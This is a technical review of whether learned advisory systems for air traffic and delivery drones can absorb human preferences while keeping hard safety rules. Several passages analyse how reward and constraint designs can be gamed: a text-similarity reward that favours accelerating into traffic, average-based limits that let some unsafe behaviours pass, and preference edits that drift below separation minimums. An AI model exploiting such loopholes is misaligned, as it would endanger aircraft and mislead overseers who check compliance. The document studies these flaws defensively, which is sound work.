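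### What inconsistency does to preference labels

If one controller picks the first of two turns three times out of four, the data are the same as if three controllers always picked it and a fourth never did. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1, in both cases. It treats disagreement between people as one person's inconsistency unless the developer includes the identity of the person who gave each label.

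Of the five experienced Swedish controllers, four preferred passing behind and one preferred passing in front. Pooling their votes gives a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.4. If the reference model starts at even odds and β is 1, the trained model will suggest passing in front 20% of the time. The four will then get an advisory they dislike 20% of the time, and the fifth will get one 80% of the time.

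As long as both turns are lawful, this is only an irritation. It matters for compliance when the same labels are also supposed to teach the model the limits. Suppose 2% of a model's advisories break a rule, and controllers reject all of those plus 25% of the lawful ones, the rate at which the Shannon controllers rejected their own solutions. Out of 1,000 advisories, they reject 20 that break a rule and 245 that are lawful, so fewer than 8% of the rejections involve a breach. If they instead reject lawful advisories at the rate at which the Shannon controllers rejected colleagues' solutions, the share falls below 5%.

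Suppose controllers reject every advisory that would break a rule, but most of their rejections reflect personal preference. A reward model trained on those rejections might still learn to identify the forbidden advisories if they share a feature in its input, such as a closest approach below 5 miles. Asking controllers to give a reason for each rejection would help a great deal, but they would then be labelling compliance as well as preference.

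Consistency is also a limited goal, because a controller who always takes the same shortcut is perfectly consistent, and a personal model will learn that habit more accurately as a result. Westin and colleagues accept that strategic conformance has no bearing on the quality of a decision and will sometimes reproduce human errors. Westin also raises the ethical concern that a system built to match its user can gain trust regardless of how well it performs.

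Westin also doubts that personal styles belong everywhere. Controllers work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, so they need to predict what a colleague has set up. Their training deliberately suppresses some individual differences. The 2015 follow-up therefore treats conformance mainly as a way to introduce a new tool. The system would start by imitating the controller, then move towards better solutions as trust developed. This makes sense if "better" is defined independently of the controller's approval, as the written rules already do for compliance.

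### MAHALO's personal, group and optimised advisories

MAHALO tried to replace the recordings with trained models. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. These controllers were much more experienced than the Shannon group, averaging 21 years in Italy and 17 in Sweden.

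In the first phase, each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand (six scenarios, each repeated six times). The researchers used these solutions to train a neural network to predict, from an image of the traffic display, which aircraft the controller would turn and by how much, in bands of about five degrees. This was supervised learning from recorded solutions, and no controller compared pairs of advisories.

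The researchers planned to train one network per controller, but there was too little data and the personal networks did not perform well enough. They instead built each personal model by hand, looking for a pattern in the controller's six solutions to each conflict. The group networks had enough data, with 720 examples in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden.

Lack of data may not have been the only obstacle, because the bands recorded the choice of aircraft and the direction and size of the turn, which are the details on which MUFASA's controllers varied most. Most of the MAHALO controllers varied in them too. Westin and colleagues review an earlier experiment that had more success. It trained personal models for 12 novices, which predicted their choices better than a pooled model did and worked best for the most consistent people. Personal models are therefore possible, but three hours of an operational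 controller's time may not be enough to train one.

The third type of advisory did not use the controllers' solutions. A reinforcement learning agent adjusted an existing algorithm that treats other aircraft as repelling charges and the destination as an attracting one. The agent chose how far ahead to act and how much separation to aim for in order to avoid losses of separation and keep detours short.

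Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised a simulated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn whenever it found a conflict. Each controller saw two scenarios nine times, once for each combination of three types of advisory and three levels of explanation. The lowest level showed only a line for the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings that other traffic blocked, and the highest also gave a written explanation with the intended separation. Controllers could accept the turn, nudge it by a few degrees or change it more thoroughly. Those in Sweden could also reject it.

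| Site and scenario | Closest approach the optimised advisory aimed for | Advisories with the highest agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised, ahead of both personal and group |
| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised, ahead of group |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, ahead of optimised |

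No type of advisory did best everywhere. In Italy's scenario A, controllers rated the optimised advisories as more like their own solutions than the personal ones, which suggests that some of the hand-built personal models did not represent the controllers well. Westin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Union's summary of the project, reports that personalisation affected responses, but not in a uniform direction, and the table supports this more cautious conclusion.

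More explanation did not reliably raise acceptance either. In Italy's scenario B, it raised agreement with the group advisories but lowered agreement with the personal and optimised ones. Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped controllers see the system's target separation and object if they wanted a different one. It is reasonable for an explanation to do this, even though it lowers the acceptance rate.

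### The margin that controllers prefer

To test this idea, the researchers split the controllers at each site by how close their own usual separation was to the optimised advisory's target. The closer group tended to respond better. In Sweden's scenario B with the fullest explanation, the closer group changed the separation by a median of 1.05 nautical miles and the other group by 3.24. In Italy's scenario B, the medians were zero and 2.57 nautical miles.

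The evidence is suggestive but thin. Each group had only seven to nine controllers. Seven measures, four scenarios and three levels of explanation give 84 comparisons, of which about four should reach the 5% threshold by chance. Eleven did, one of them in the wrong direction. The optimised advisories also differed in more than their margins. In Italy they came early and involved small turns, while in Sweden they came later than most of the personal ones, so controllers who disliked them there may have been objecting to the timing.

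Every one of these optimised targets was above 5 miles. Both Swedish groups reduced the separation in scenario B, but taking even 3.24 miles off a target of 10.5 leaves more than 7. MAHALO therefore compared separations that were all comfortably above 5 miles, so its acceptance rates do not measure compliance.

Preference training on these edits would push a model toward smaller separations. A controller's change from 10.5 miles to 7.3, for example, would count as a preference for the smaller margin. With enough such records, the model may well learn that less separation is preferable over the whole range it has seen. Nothing in the data shows that this preference has to stop at 5 miles, because no controller in the experiment had to refuse an advisory for being too close. Whether the model would rank 4 miles above 7 depends on how it extrapolates.

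The project's own guidelines offer a way around this problem. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) recommends target separation as a suitable setting to personalise. It also says that future systems should aim to do more than imitate controllers, and should explain any departure from a controller's preference. A controller could then choose 7 miles or 10, while the software refused any setting below the applicable minimum plus any margin needed to ensure separation. Learning this single number also takes far less data from each controller than training a network to predict whole solutions.

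Learning from edited advisories is also difficult because the advisory itself influences the controller's response. CORDIS notes that MAHALO's advisories always turned one aircraft, whereas some controllers would have turned both slightly. The suggestion became a reference point for their judgement. If a developer retrains a model on responses to its own advisories, the labels will partly reflect what the previous version proposed, and solutions it never proposed may rarely appear.

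### When people accepted a breach

None of these experiments produced a documented case of operators approving a rule violation. Road vehicles provide a clear one.

In October 2020 Tesla released a function in its "Full Self-Driving" test software that let cars roll through junctions where every approach has a stop sign. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, lists seven conditions for doing so. The function had to be enabled in the driver's profile, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

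The conditions deal carefully with the risk of a collision, but none covers whether the car may legally keep moving. Rolling through a stop sign is illegal in most states, according to Motor Authority. After two meetings with the regulator, Tesla decided on a recall on 20 January 2022 and disabled the function in 53,822 vehicles. It knew of no collisions or injuries. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issues and that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear.

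Musk may have been right about the risk at any particular junction, but a stop sign is a hard rule that applies even when the view is clear and the driver consents to not stopping. The function stayed in use for 15 months. If there were no crashes or complaints during that time, anyone measuring acceptability would have considered it a success.

The recall report describes the rolling stop as a designed function with seven explicit conditions. It doesn't mention training on human preferences or on recordings of human driving, so the case is not evidence that preference-based fine-tuning caused a violation. It shows that developers can deliberately build an accepted habit into a product, and that a written rule can have the wrong content. A written rule to "come to a complete stop" instead of the seven conditions would have complied.

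Tesla's software still had problems at junctions after the rolling-stop function was removed. In February 2023, the company recalled 362,758 vehicles because the software could, among other things, drive straight on from a turn-only lane or fail to stop completely (Fortune, 2023). Those failures may have had a different cause from the rolling stop.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported a series of such incidents, including some after Waymo had updated the software. Waymo treated the behaviour as a software fault. No public evidence links it to preference training, and there is no sign that passengers or anyone else had approved of it. The case is relevant here only because it shows that a system can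 break a well-known rule even when accepted practice doesn't encourage it.

### Visual separation at Washington

In aviation's most serious recent example, which involved no learned system, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided on 29 January 2025 as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The controller had approved the helicopter crew's request for visual separation. Under this procedure, a pilot who reports seeing the other aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it, and the usual radar minimum no longer applies between the two.

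Visual separation is lawful, and it is popular because it lets a busy airport handle more traffic. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, named the air traffic system's overreliance on it as part of the probable cause. The NTSB also blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to an approach path, and for failing to review the route or act on earlier warnings. It found that the helicopter crew had not applied visual separation effectively.

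The helicopter was also above the route's hard limit of 200 feet when the aircraft collided at about 280 feet. The NTSB found that errors in the helicopter's altimeters had probably led the crew to believe they were lower. But obeying the limit would not have ensured separation either. In an urgent report in March 2025, the NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet could pass as little as 75 feet below a jet approaching that runway.

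The same report counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day, when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

Training data from this traffic would have included thousands of close passes, nearly all uneventful and many presumably approved by both controller and pilot, so a model could easily have learned that such passes were normal. A program that checked each clearance against the rules might not have flagged them either, because visual separation sets no fixed distance once the pilot accepts responsibility. To prevent these encounters, someone had to examine the recorded distances and then move the route or restrict the procedure.

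## What happened when fine-tuned models had to keep aircraft apart?

In the acceptance experiments, a controller could always overrule the software, so they give little evidence of what happens when a model directs aircraft itself. Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, using simulated small delivery drones. They fine-tuned a language model in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by a method they call preference-based. Both versions had fewer near mid-air collisions than the original model, and the supervised version had the fewest, but neither eliminated them.

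### The drones and the labels

The simulated drones flew over Frisco, Texas, in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. Each training scenario had 20 to 30 drones on four to six routes, with two merging points and one intersection. The two types of drone, based on models from Wing and Amazon, differed in top speed and in how far they could detect other traffic (1,000 or 750 metres). At each step a drone could accelerate, hold its speed or decelerate. It could not turn or climb, so it had to reach each merging point or intersection at a different time from the other drones.

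Drone companies rarely publish operational data, so Sharifi and colleagues wrote a policy of if-then rules to supply the correct answers. Far from the next waypoint, a drone slows down if another is ahead of it within a safety distance, and speeds up if the other is behind. Near the waypoint, it slows down for any drone ahead. If two drones are already very close, the faster one accelerates and the slower one decelerates. If their speeds are equal, one chosen at random accelerates and the other decelerates.

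Running this policy in BlueSky produced more than 38,000 labelled situations in under ten minutes. Software then turned each situation into a short written description, with phrases such as "very safe" next to the distances. The model had to reply to each one with one of the three actions.

The model may be unable to learn some of these labels from the descriptions. Each description covers at most two drones, both ahead, but one of the rules depends on a drone behind. The tie-break for two drones that meet at equal speed also needs a joint decision, but in operation the model receives each drone's description separately, so nothing makes it choose opposite actions for the two.

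The base model was Qwen-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model with extra training in mathematics. Both versions used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added weights. Training each version took one pass through the data on two consumer graphics cards, which lasted about 6 hours for supervised fine-tuning and 14 hours for the other method.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

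The other method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning. For each situation x the model writes K answers, here four, and a reward function R scores them. The advantage of answer k is its reward minus the average for the group:

A_k = R(x, y_k) − (1/K) · Σ_j R(x, y_j)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. To keep each update small, it minimises

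−average of min( ρ_k · A_k , clip(ρ_k, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_k )

where ρ_k is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. The clip function limits that ratio. With ε = 0.2, for instance, a good answer brings no further gain in that update once it is 20% more likely than before.

Sharifi and colleagues' reward has two parts. The action part is +0.5 if the answer's action matches the label and −0.5 if it doesn't. The format part measures how closely the text matches the reference reply by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other.

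Suppose the label is "Decelerate" and the model gives the four answers in the table. The two parts have equal weight here, and the format part is the plain similarity score.

| Answer | Action part | Format part | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decelerate | +0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | +0.84 |
| Hold | −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.26 | −0.40 |
| Accelerate | −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.22 |
| Accelerate | −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.22 |

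The correct answer earns a reward, but "Accelerate" differs from "Decelerate" by only two letters, so speeding up towards the other drone earns more than holding speed.

This matters most when all four answers are wrong. The action parts are equal and cancel, so only the spelling affects the advantages. If the model answers "Accelerate" three times and "Hold" once, the advantages are +0.05 and −0.14, and training makes acceleration more likely in a situation where the rules call for slowing down. The size of the effect depends on the weights, but any positive weight on the format part pushes in this direction. Groups of four wrong answers would not have been rare early in training. The base model chose the labelled action in 27% of test situations, and if each sample had that chance of being right, all four would be wrong 28% of the time.

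The paper's general description of its method includes a reward that favours separation, right of way and cautious manoeuvres, but the reward in the experiment only checked whether answers matched the label. Nobody compared two answers, and no reward model was trained on human judgements. GRPO can work with human preferences if a reward model supplies the scores, but here both versions of the model learned from the same program.

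### Accuracy on single decisions

The base model was right in 27% of the situations held back from training, the GRPO model in 53% and the supervised model in 88%. Picking one of the three actions at random would score 33%, so the base model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come only from learning to give usable answers.

The paper also gives precision, recall and F1 scores, which normally show what kinds of mistakes a classifier makes. But precision is 75% for all three models, and recall is three quarters of accuracy for each. This pattern would result if every wrong answer were put into a fourth category and the scores were averaged over four categories instead of three. If so, the scores add almost nothing to the accuracy figures, and we can't tell from them whether the 12% of answers the supervised model got wrong were mostly harmless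 holds or accelerations into traffic.

### Collisions in the simulator

In the second test, the model flew ten drones in each of three new scenarios, and the rule-based policy flew the other drones. Each scenario ran for ten episodes. The success rate is the share of model-flown drones that completed the scenario without a near mid-air collision.

| Scenario and model | Near mid-air collisions per episode | Between two model-flown drones | With a rule-flown drone | Success rate |
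|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, base | 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 12% |
| A, supervised | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 77% |
| A, GRPO | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 57% |
| B, base | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 20% |
| B, supervised | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 62% |
| B, GRPO | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 27% |
| C, base | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5% |
| C, supervised | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 52% |
| C, GRPO | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 42% |

Supervised fine-tuning cut near mid-air collisions by 71% in scenario A and by about half in the other two scenarios. Even so, the best result in the table is still one near mid-air collision per episode among ten drones.

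The differences between the two fine-tuned models are less certain, because ten episodes is a small sample. The supervised model's lead is probably real in scenarios A and B, where it is a little over two standard errors. Chance could easily produce its lead in scenario C or GRPO's improvement over the base model in scenario B, since each is only about one standard error.

Sharifi and colleagues suggest that GRPO can improve coordination between model-flown drones, because the GRPO model had the fewest collisions between them in scenario C. That suggestion rests on six encounters in ten episodes, compared with eight for the supervised model. The GRPO model's figures around rule-flown drones were slightly worse than the base model's in scenarios B and C. A fleet that behaves well only around drones flown by the same model would be hard to admit to shared airspace.

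The success rates are also too low for collisions alone to explain. In scenario A, the base model's collisions involved at most 6.2 of its ten drones per episode, but nearly nine failed. The other failed drones presumably never finished, which is possible because a drone can slow to a complete stop. Stopping avoids some collisions, so the collision count alone may make a model that blocks the route look better than it is.

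The most useful missing figure is the number of collisions per episode when the rule-based policy flies every drone, a benchmark Sharifi and colleagues leave to future work. If it is close to zero, nearly all the supervised model's collisions come from imperfect imitation. If it is close to one, the model has copied a policy that was not safe enough, and more training on the same labels would not help.

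Speed is also a practical problem. The base model took about 0.2 seconds to answer for one drone, and the time grew in proportion to the number of drones. Answering for ten drones in turn would take about 2 seconds, enough time for the faster type to fly 90 metres. The rules that supplied the labels would presumably run far faster.

### Why GRPO did worse here

The result is weak evidence against preference-based fine-tuning in general. During supervised fine-tuning, the model saw the correct answer in every situation, but during GRPO it saw the correct answer only when one of its four samples happened to be right. GRPO also used a learning rate 20 times smaller. Sharifi and colleagues say that limited hardware restricted the number of samples and probably made training less stable.

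GRPO also started from the base model. Applying it to the 88% model, which is the usual order, would have been a better test of what it adds. A reward based on what happened in the simulator, instead of on the label, might have done better still, because it could have penalized a collision more than a harmless deviation from the rules.

The experiment shows how hard it is to get a rule into a model through examples, even in favourable conditions. One fixed program wrote all the labels, so they weren't affected by tired raters, local habits or disagreements between colleagues. The supervised model still departed from the rules in about one decision in eight. Qwen-Math-7B is a small model from 2024 and was trained on the data only once, so a stronger model with more training would very likely be more accurate. But the system had no constraint layer, so every wrong answer went straight to a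 drone. A more accurate model would give fewer wrong answers, but those would still reach the drones.

The experiment also covers only a small part of compliance. It counts near mid-air collisions but not losses of separation at a larger minimum distance, and it does not include closed airspace or exit conditions.

### Other language models in the controller's role

A project at NASA's Ames Research Center had more success with a much smaller language model. In *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, Xue, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to steer one aircraft past five others to a waypoint. At each step the model could turn the aircraft by up to 45 degrees either way. The share of 1,000 simulated episodes in which the aircraft arrived without a collision rose from 65.9% to 94.8%.

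The paper describes the model as a surrogate for a human controller, but the model wasn't trained on any controller's decisions. Its reward was a formula that penalises intrusions, large turns and pointing away from the waypoint. The model's success is therefore evidence about reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward.

The starting point also makes the improvement look larger than it is. An untrained neural network, which effectively steers at random, succeeded in 64.3% of episodes, so the untrained GPT-2 contributed almost nothing. A conventional network with 12,000 trainable parameters reached 96.1% after training, slightly better than GPT-2 with over 7 million. GPT-2's performance began to decline after 20,000 training episodes. Even at its best, it failed in about 52 of the 1,000 episodes.

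*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (August 2026) comes closer to comparing models with a real controller. It tested nine models on realistic exchanges and scored their transmissions against a human controller's. The models used prompts and examples, with no preference training. The best setup scored 0.31 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap on which identical texts score 1. Giving the models a worked transcript raised the similarity for eight of the nine but did not improve their scores from an automated judge, which suggests that they learned controllers' phrasing from the example but not their decision-making.

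Word overlap, like the format part of the GRPO reward, can give a wrong instruction a high score. "Turn left heading 270" and "turn right heading 270" are nearly identical as text. Neither overlap nor a judge's score measures the distance between two aircraft, so these results don't establish a rate of compliance.

In that study, the models did much better when they received the true history of the conversation instead of the history their own earlier replies had created. Mistakes accumulated because each one led to a situation that a competent controller would not have produced. This may help explain the drone results. If a drone has learned only from traffic under the rule-based policy, one wrong acceleration may leave it facing an arrangement of traffic that hardly appears in its training data.

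Professionals grading whole runs, as the instructors did in Carvell and colleagues' study, would catch some of this, but neither agent in that study had learned from such grades.

### Preferences from a person, and from a program

The clearest case of a flying machine trained on a person's comparisons is an aerobatic drone. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) showed one annotator pairs of short simulated flights and asked which was better. The annotator labelled 1,000 pairs and skipped another 64 that were too close to judge. The whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting model flew a real 220-gram drone through repeated vertical loops without further training.

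The same annotator had earlier written a reward formula for the manoeuvre. Excluding ties, the formula matched the annotator's choices on only 60.7% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Merk and colleagues conclude that a formula cannot easily capture smoothness, timing and visual impression.

This is a warning against using rule-made labels in place of human preferences, as the Frisco experiment did. The two would presumably differ less on separation, which people can read off a display, than on the beauty of a loop. Still, a model trained on controllers' choices could turn out quite different from one trained on rules written to stand in for those choices.

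Merk and colleagues did not test any airspace limit or minimum distance. They do note that an annotator's judgement depends on the viewing angle, and that the annotator can see the shape of a flight but not quantities such as rotation rates or energy use. Preferences therefore cannot enforce limits on such quantities.

Their method also adds a bonus to the reward wherever several copies of the reward model give different estimates, so that the drone flies unfamiliar manoeuvres and the annotator can rate them. This is sensible in a simulator, but in live traffic it would send aircraft towards situations where the reward model is least reliable.

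Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, trained a simulated fast jet to chase another without dropping below a hard altitude limit of 50 units. They aimed to capture pilots' judgement, but in the experiments a program supplied the preferences. It compared pairs of flights using a known formula, which included a penalty of 100 for every step below the limit, and it made no errors in the main experiments.

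Bewley and colleagues used 1,000 of these comparisons to build a reward model in the form of a decision tree, which engineers can read. The best tree contained the rule almost exactly as written, giving a low reward to any altitude under 50. In 49 comparisons, one flight had gone below the floor and the other had passed through the neighbouring part of the tree. The program chose the flight that stayed above the floor every time.

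The jet still flew below the floor in 8 of 500 flights (1.6%), each about 20 seconds long. The reward model had learned the correct threshold, so the comparisons were probably not the main problem. The jet chose its actions by searching a limited number of possible futures with an imperfect learned model of its own motion. The low reward below the floor made flying there less likely but did not prevent it.

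Even small changes in method affected how well the tree learned the altitude limit. When Bewley and colleagues grew it by an older criterion, with the same number of error-free comparisons, it did not appear to learn the limit precisely. One clear advantage of the readable tree over a neural network here is that an engineer can see whether it contains the number 50 and, if it does, enforce the limit separately.

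### Models trained on controllers' own solutions

Two projects at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used real controllers' solutions. This is strictly imitation rather than preference learning, because the controllers produced solutions instead of comparing them, but it also aims to give operators advisories they would accept.

In *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, Tran, Pham and colleagues asked one controller to solve 500 conflicts, each in a scenario with five aircraft, by dragging a turning point on a screen until the path was clear. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 400 of the solutions and tested it on the other 100. Training penalized the agent for insufficient separation and, much less heavily, for the distance between its turning point and the controller's.

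Over 65% of the agent's suggestions received a total penalty below 100, which Tran and colleagues describe as close to the controller's choice. That description is generous, because they equate a penalty of 100 with turning points about 10 nautical miles apart, and two paths that turn that far apart can differ by more than the separation minimum.

The paper does not report how often the suggestions failed to keep the aircraft apart. It says that a suggestion with a penalty above 100 isn't necessarily invalid, because an invalid one would have a penalty of at least 1,000. Its formula doesn't support that. The separation term has a stated weight of 1,000, so a path that passes 4.8 miles from another aircraft, when the minimum is 5, adds only about 40 to the penalty. A suggestion could therefore violate the minimum separation and still count as close to the controller's choice.

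For the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution*, Guleria (2024) recorded how eight controllers resolved conflicts in a simulated sector of Singapore's airspace. Guleria then trained personal models for two of them, each a chain of five predictions: which aircraft to turn, when, onto what heading, how far from its route, and where it should rejoin. On conflicts not used in training, the models picked the same aircraft as the controller 93% to 95% of the time, and their headings were within about 5.5 degrees of the controller's on average. One of the two controllers supplied 612 solved conflicts, whereas MAHALO's personal networks had only 36 each.

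Guleria used a short program, rather than imitation, to keep the aircraft apart. After each prediction, the program calculates the distance between the two aircraft at their closest point of approach. If that distance is too small, the program moves the turning point half a mile further out and checks again until the path is clear. The final advisories always met the required distance in the simulations because of this program, which would have done the same for a poor imitation. The program checks only the one other aircraft in the conflict, so in busier traffic a longer detour could create a new conflict with a third.

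The thesis describes a second system without that loop, a reinforcement learning agent. Its reward combines small penalties for straying from the controller's path with a penalty of 20 for a loss of separation and a bonus of 10 for reaching the destination. The agent kept the aircraft apart in 611 of 612 test scenarios (99.8%), the best compliance figure among the models trained on people's decisions. At 1,000 advisories a day, however, the same failure rate would mean more than one loss of separation a day. With one failure in 612 scenarios, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.8%.

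At one waypoint, the agent regularly turned the aircraft to the opposite side from the one the controller chose. Guleria explains that following the controller's path while maintaining separation was difficult there. The agent departed from that path because the separation penalty was larger. With different weights, it might have followed the controller more closely and failed to maintain separation.

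Guleria then asked six other controllers to rank three solutions to each of 20 conflicts: the imitation model's prediction, the fastest route through the sector, and a compromise. In the 114 usable rankings, the model's prediction came first 70 times (61.4%), the fastest route 26 times and the compromise 18 times. Controllers said they disliked the fastest routes because these left little room for uncertainty. So in this experiment they preferred wider margins, whereas some of MAHALO's controllers had reduced the margins they were offered.

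The imitation's lead may be partly due to the display, which always showed the imitation third, in green, and the fastest route first, in red. Every option displayed had already passed a separation check, so the controllers' rankings could not teach a model to accept a loss of separation.

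## Can a safety limit itself be learned from people's judgements?

In Guleria's second system, the agent learned style from a controller's solutions and separation from a hand-written penalty. A more ambitious approach learns the limit from people as well. Raters say which behaviour is unsafe, and training treats their answers as a constraint, separate from their preferences. Researchers have tested this on simulated robots, cars and small drones rather than on air traffic, so the violation rates don't carry over to air traffic, but the kind of guarantee each method can give does.

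### A limit on average cost

Most of this work uses the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states (such as the positions of all the aircraft), actions (the possible advisories), the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step, such as 1 for every second in closed airspace, and a limit b on the total. The aim is to find the policy, or way of choosing actions, that solves

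maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ b

where E means the average over everything that could happen under that policy. Many versions also discount later steps. With a discount of 1% per step, a breach at step 200 counts only 13% as much as one at the start.

Suppose a flight can go straight through an active restricted area or around it. The direct route earns a reward of 10 but spends 20 seconds inside the area. The detour earns 4 and stays outside. If the limit is an average of 1 second inside per flight, the best policy takes the direct route 5% of the time, which averages exactly 1 second inside and a reward of 4.3. In 1,000 flights, it enters the area 50 times and still meets the limit. These incursions result from the optimal policy rather than from training errors, because that policy uses the whole allowance whenever doing so earns more reward.

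Lagrangian training uses the kind of self-adjusting penalty described earlier, with a weight ν:

L = E[total reward] − ν · (E[total cost] − b)

Training adjusts the policy to increase L. It also raises ν when the average cost is above b and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average cost is below b. In the example, the two routes score the same at ν = 0.3, since 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4. The direct route scores higher when ν is below 0.3, and the detour scores higher when ν is above it. Training can therefore swing between the two routes, and a developer who saves the policy at the wrong moment may get one that always flies through the area.

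Setting b to zero would express a hard rule, because costs can't be negative and so an average of zero requires a cost of zero on essentially every flight. But a network that gives every action some probability can't reach an average of exactly zero, and no finite set of test flights can confirm one. The experiments below mostly allow a substantial cost per run.

### PREFINE: retraining a policy to be safer

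Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, start from a policy that already earns high rewards and use preferences to reduce its cost. Their method adapts direct preference optimisation to sequences of actions:

1. Train the starting policy to imitate high-reward runs, whatever their cost.
2. Select 100 high-reward runs with a total cost below the limit and 20 runs above it.
3. At each step of a safe run, let the current policy suggest an alternative action, and treat the recorded action as preferred. At each step of an unsafe run, treat the recorded action as rejected and the alternative as preferred.
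4. Update the policy on these pairs, and repeat with new alternatives.

For a step in a safe run, with recorded action a⁺ and alternative a⁻, training minimises

−log σ( β · [ log(π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)) ] ) − λ · log π(a⁺)

The first part is the formula for direct preference optimisation. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the safe action, weighted by λ and applied only to safe runs. Without the second part, the policy's reward collapsed within 10,000 training steps.

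Nobody checks whether the alternative in each pair is better or worse than the recorded action. By Verma and colleagues' own measure, 62% of the comparisons on one running task still had contradictory safety labels after 200,000 training steps, as did 38% on another. The comparisons evidently help anyway, because on the first task, imitating the safe runs alone left the cost at about four times the limit, while PREFINE brought it down to 0.15 times.

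The tests covered 12 tasks from DSRL, a public collection of recorded simulator runs. In these tasks, simulated robots had to stay below a set speed or avoid certain areas. The table averages the published results over the 12 tasks. Reward is scaled so that 1 is roughly the best in the recordings, and a task counts as over the limit if its average cost exceeded the allowance.

| Method | Average reward | Tasks over the limit |
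|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.87 | 12 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 1 |
| Imitating the safe runs only | 0.57 | 6 |
| SafeDICE, which matches the distribution of safe behaviour | 0.54 | 2 |
| Preference learning without the supervised term | 0.44 | 5 |
| CPQ, which penalises unsafe actions using known costs | 0.15 | 2 |

PREFINE has the best combination of reward and cost, although it loses about a quarter of the starting policy's reward. On the remaining task, where a simulated car drives in a circle, the cost fell from 4.58 times the limit to 1.23 times. PREFINE uses the limit only to sort the runs into safe and unsafe. Its loss, unlike a Lagrangian, has no penalty that increases when the policy's own cost is too high, so training doesn't respond to an overrun like this one.

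Sorting whole runs by total cost creates a more basic problem for hard rules. One of the limits tested was 30, so a run with a cost of 29 could enter the safe set. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that some actions in a "safe" run are themselves unsafe. The supervised term then makes those actions more likely along with the rest. A flight that briefly entered a restricted area could become an example to imitate because it followed the rules for the rest of the hour.

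The preferences in these tests also came from the benchmark's recorded costs, so the tests show what PREFINE can do when a program knows the cost of every run. They don't show how well it would work with people's judgements.

### PreSA: separate labels for preference and safety

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) use two kinds of label in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. Raters compare two short segments of behaviour on how well they accomplish the task, and separately mark each segment as safe or unsafe. They can therefore judge a fast but dangerous segment better at the task and still mark it unsafe. In the same way, a controller might prefer the shortcut past the restricted area but still mark it unsafe because it is a breach.

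The method, PreSA, learns neither a reward model nor a cost model. It scores each segment by how much more likely its actions have become since the start of training:

score = β · Σ log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ) )

It then compares that score with the average over all segments. With y = +1 for a safe label and −1 for an unsafe one, the quantity

p = σ( y · (score − average score) )

is high when the policy has moved towards a safe segment or away from an unsafe one. Gong and colleagues first define the acceptable policies as those for which p is at least δ on every segment, with δ usually 0.9 or 0.95. The problem they actually solve requires only that the average of p reach δ. Training minimises the preference loss plus ν · (δ − average p), adjusting ν as before.

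Changing "every" to "average" lets a policy pass even when p is very low on a few segments. If p is 0.99 on 96 segments and 0.01 on the other four, the average is 0.951 and the policy passes at δ = 0.95. Those four could all be unsafe segments that training has made far more likely.

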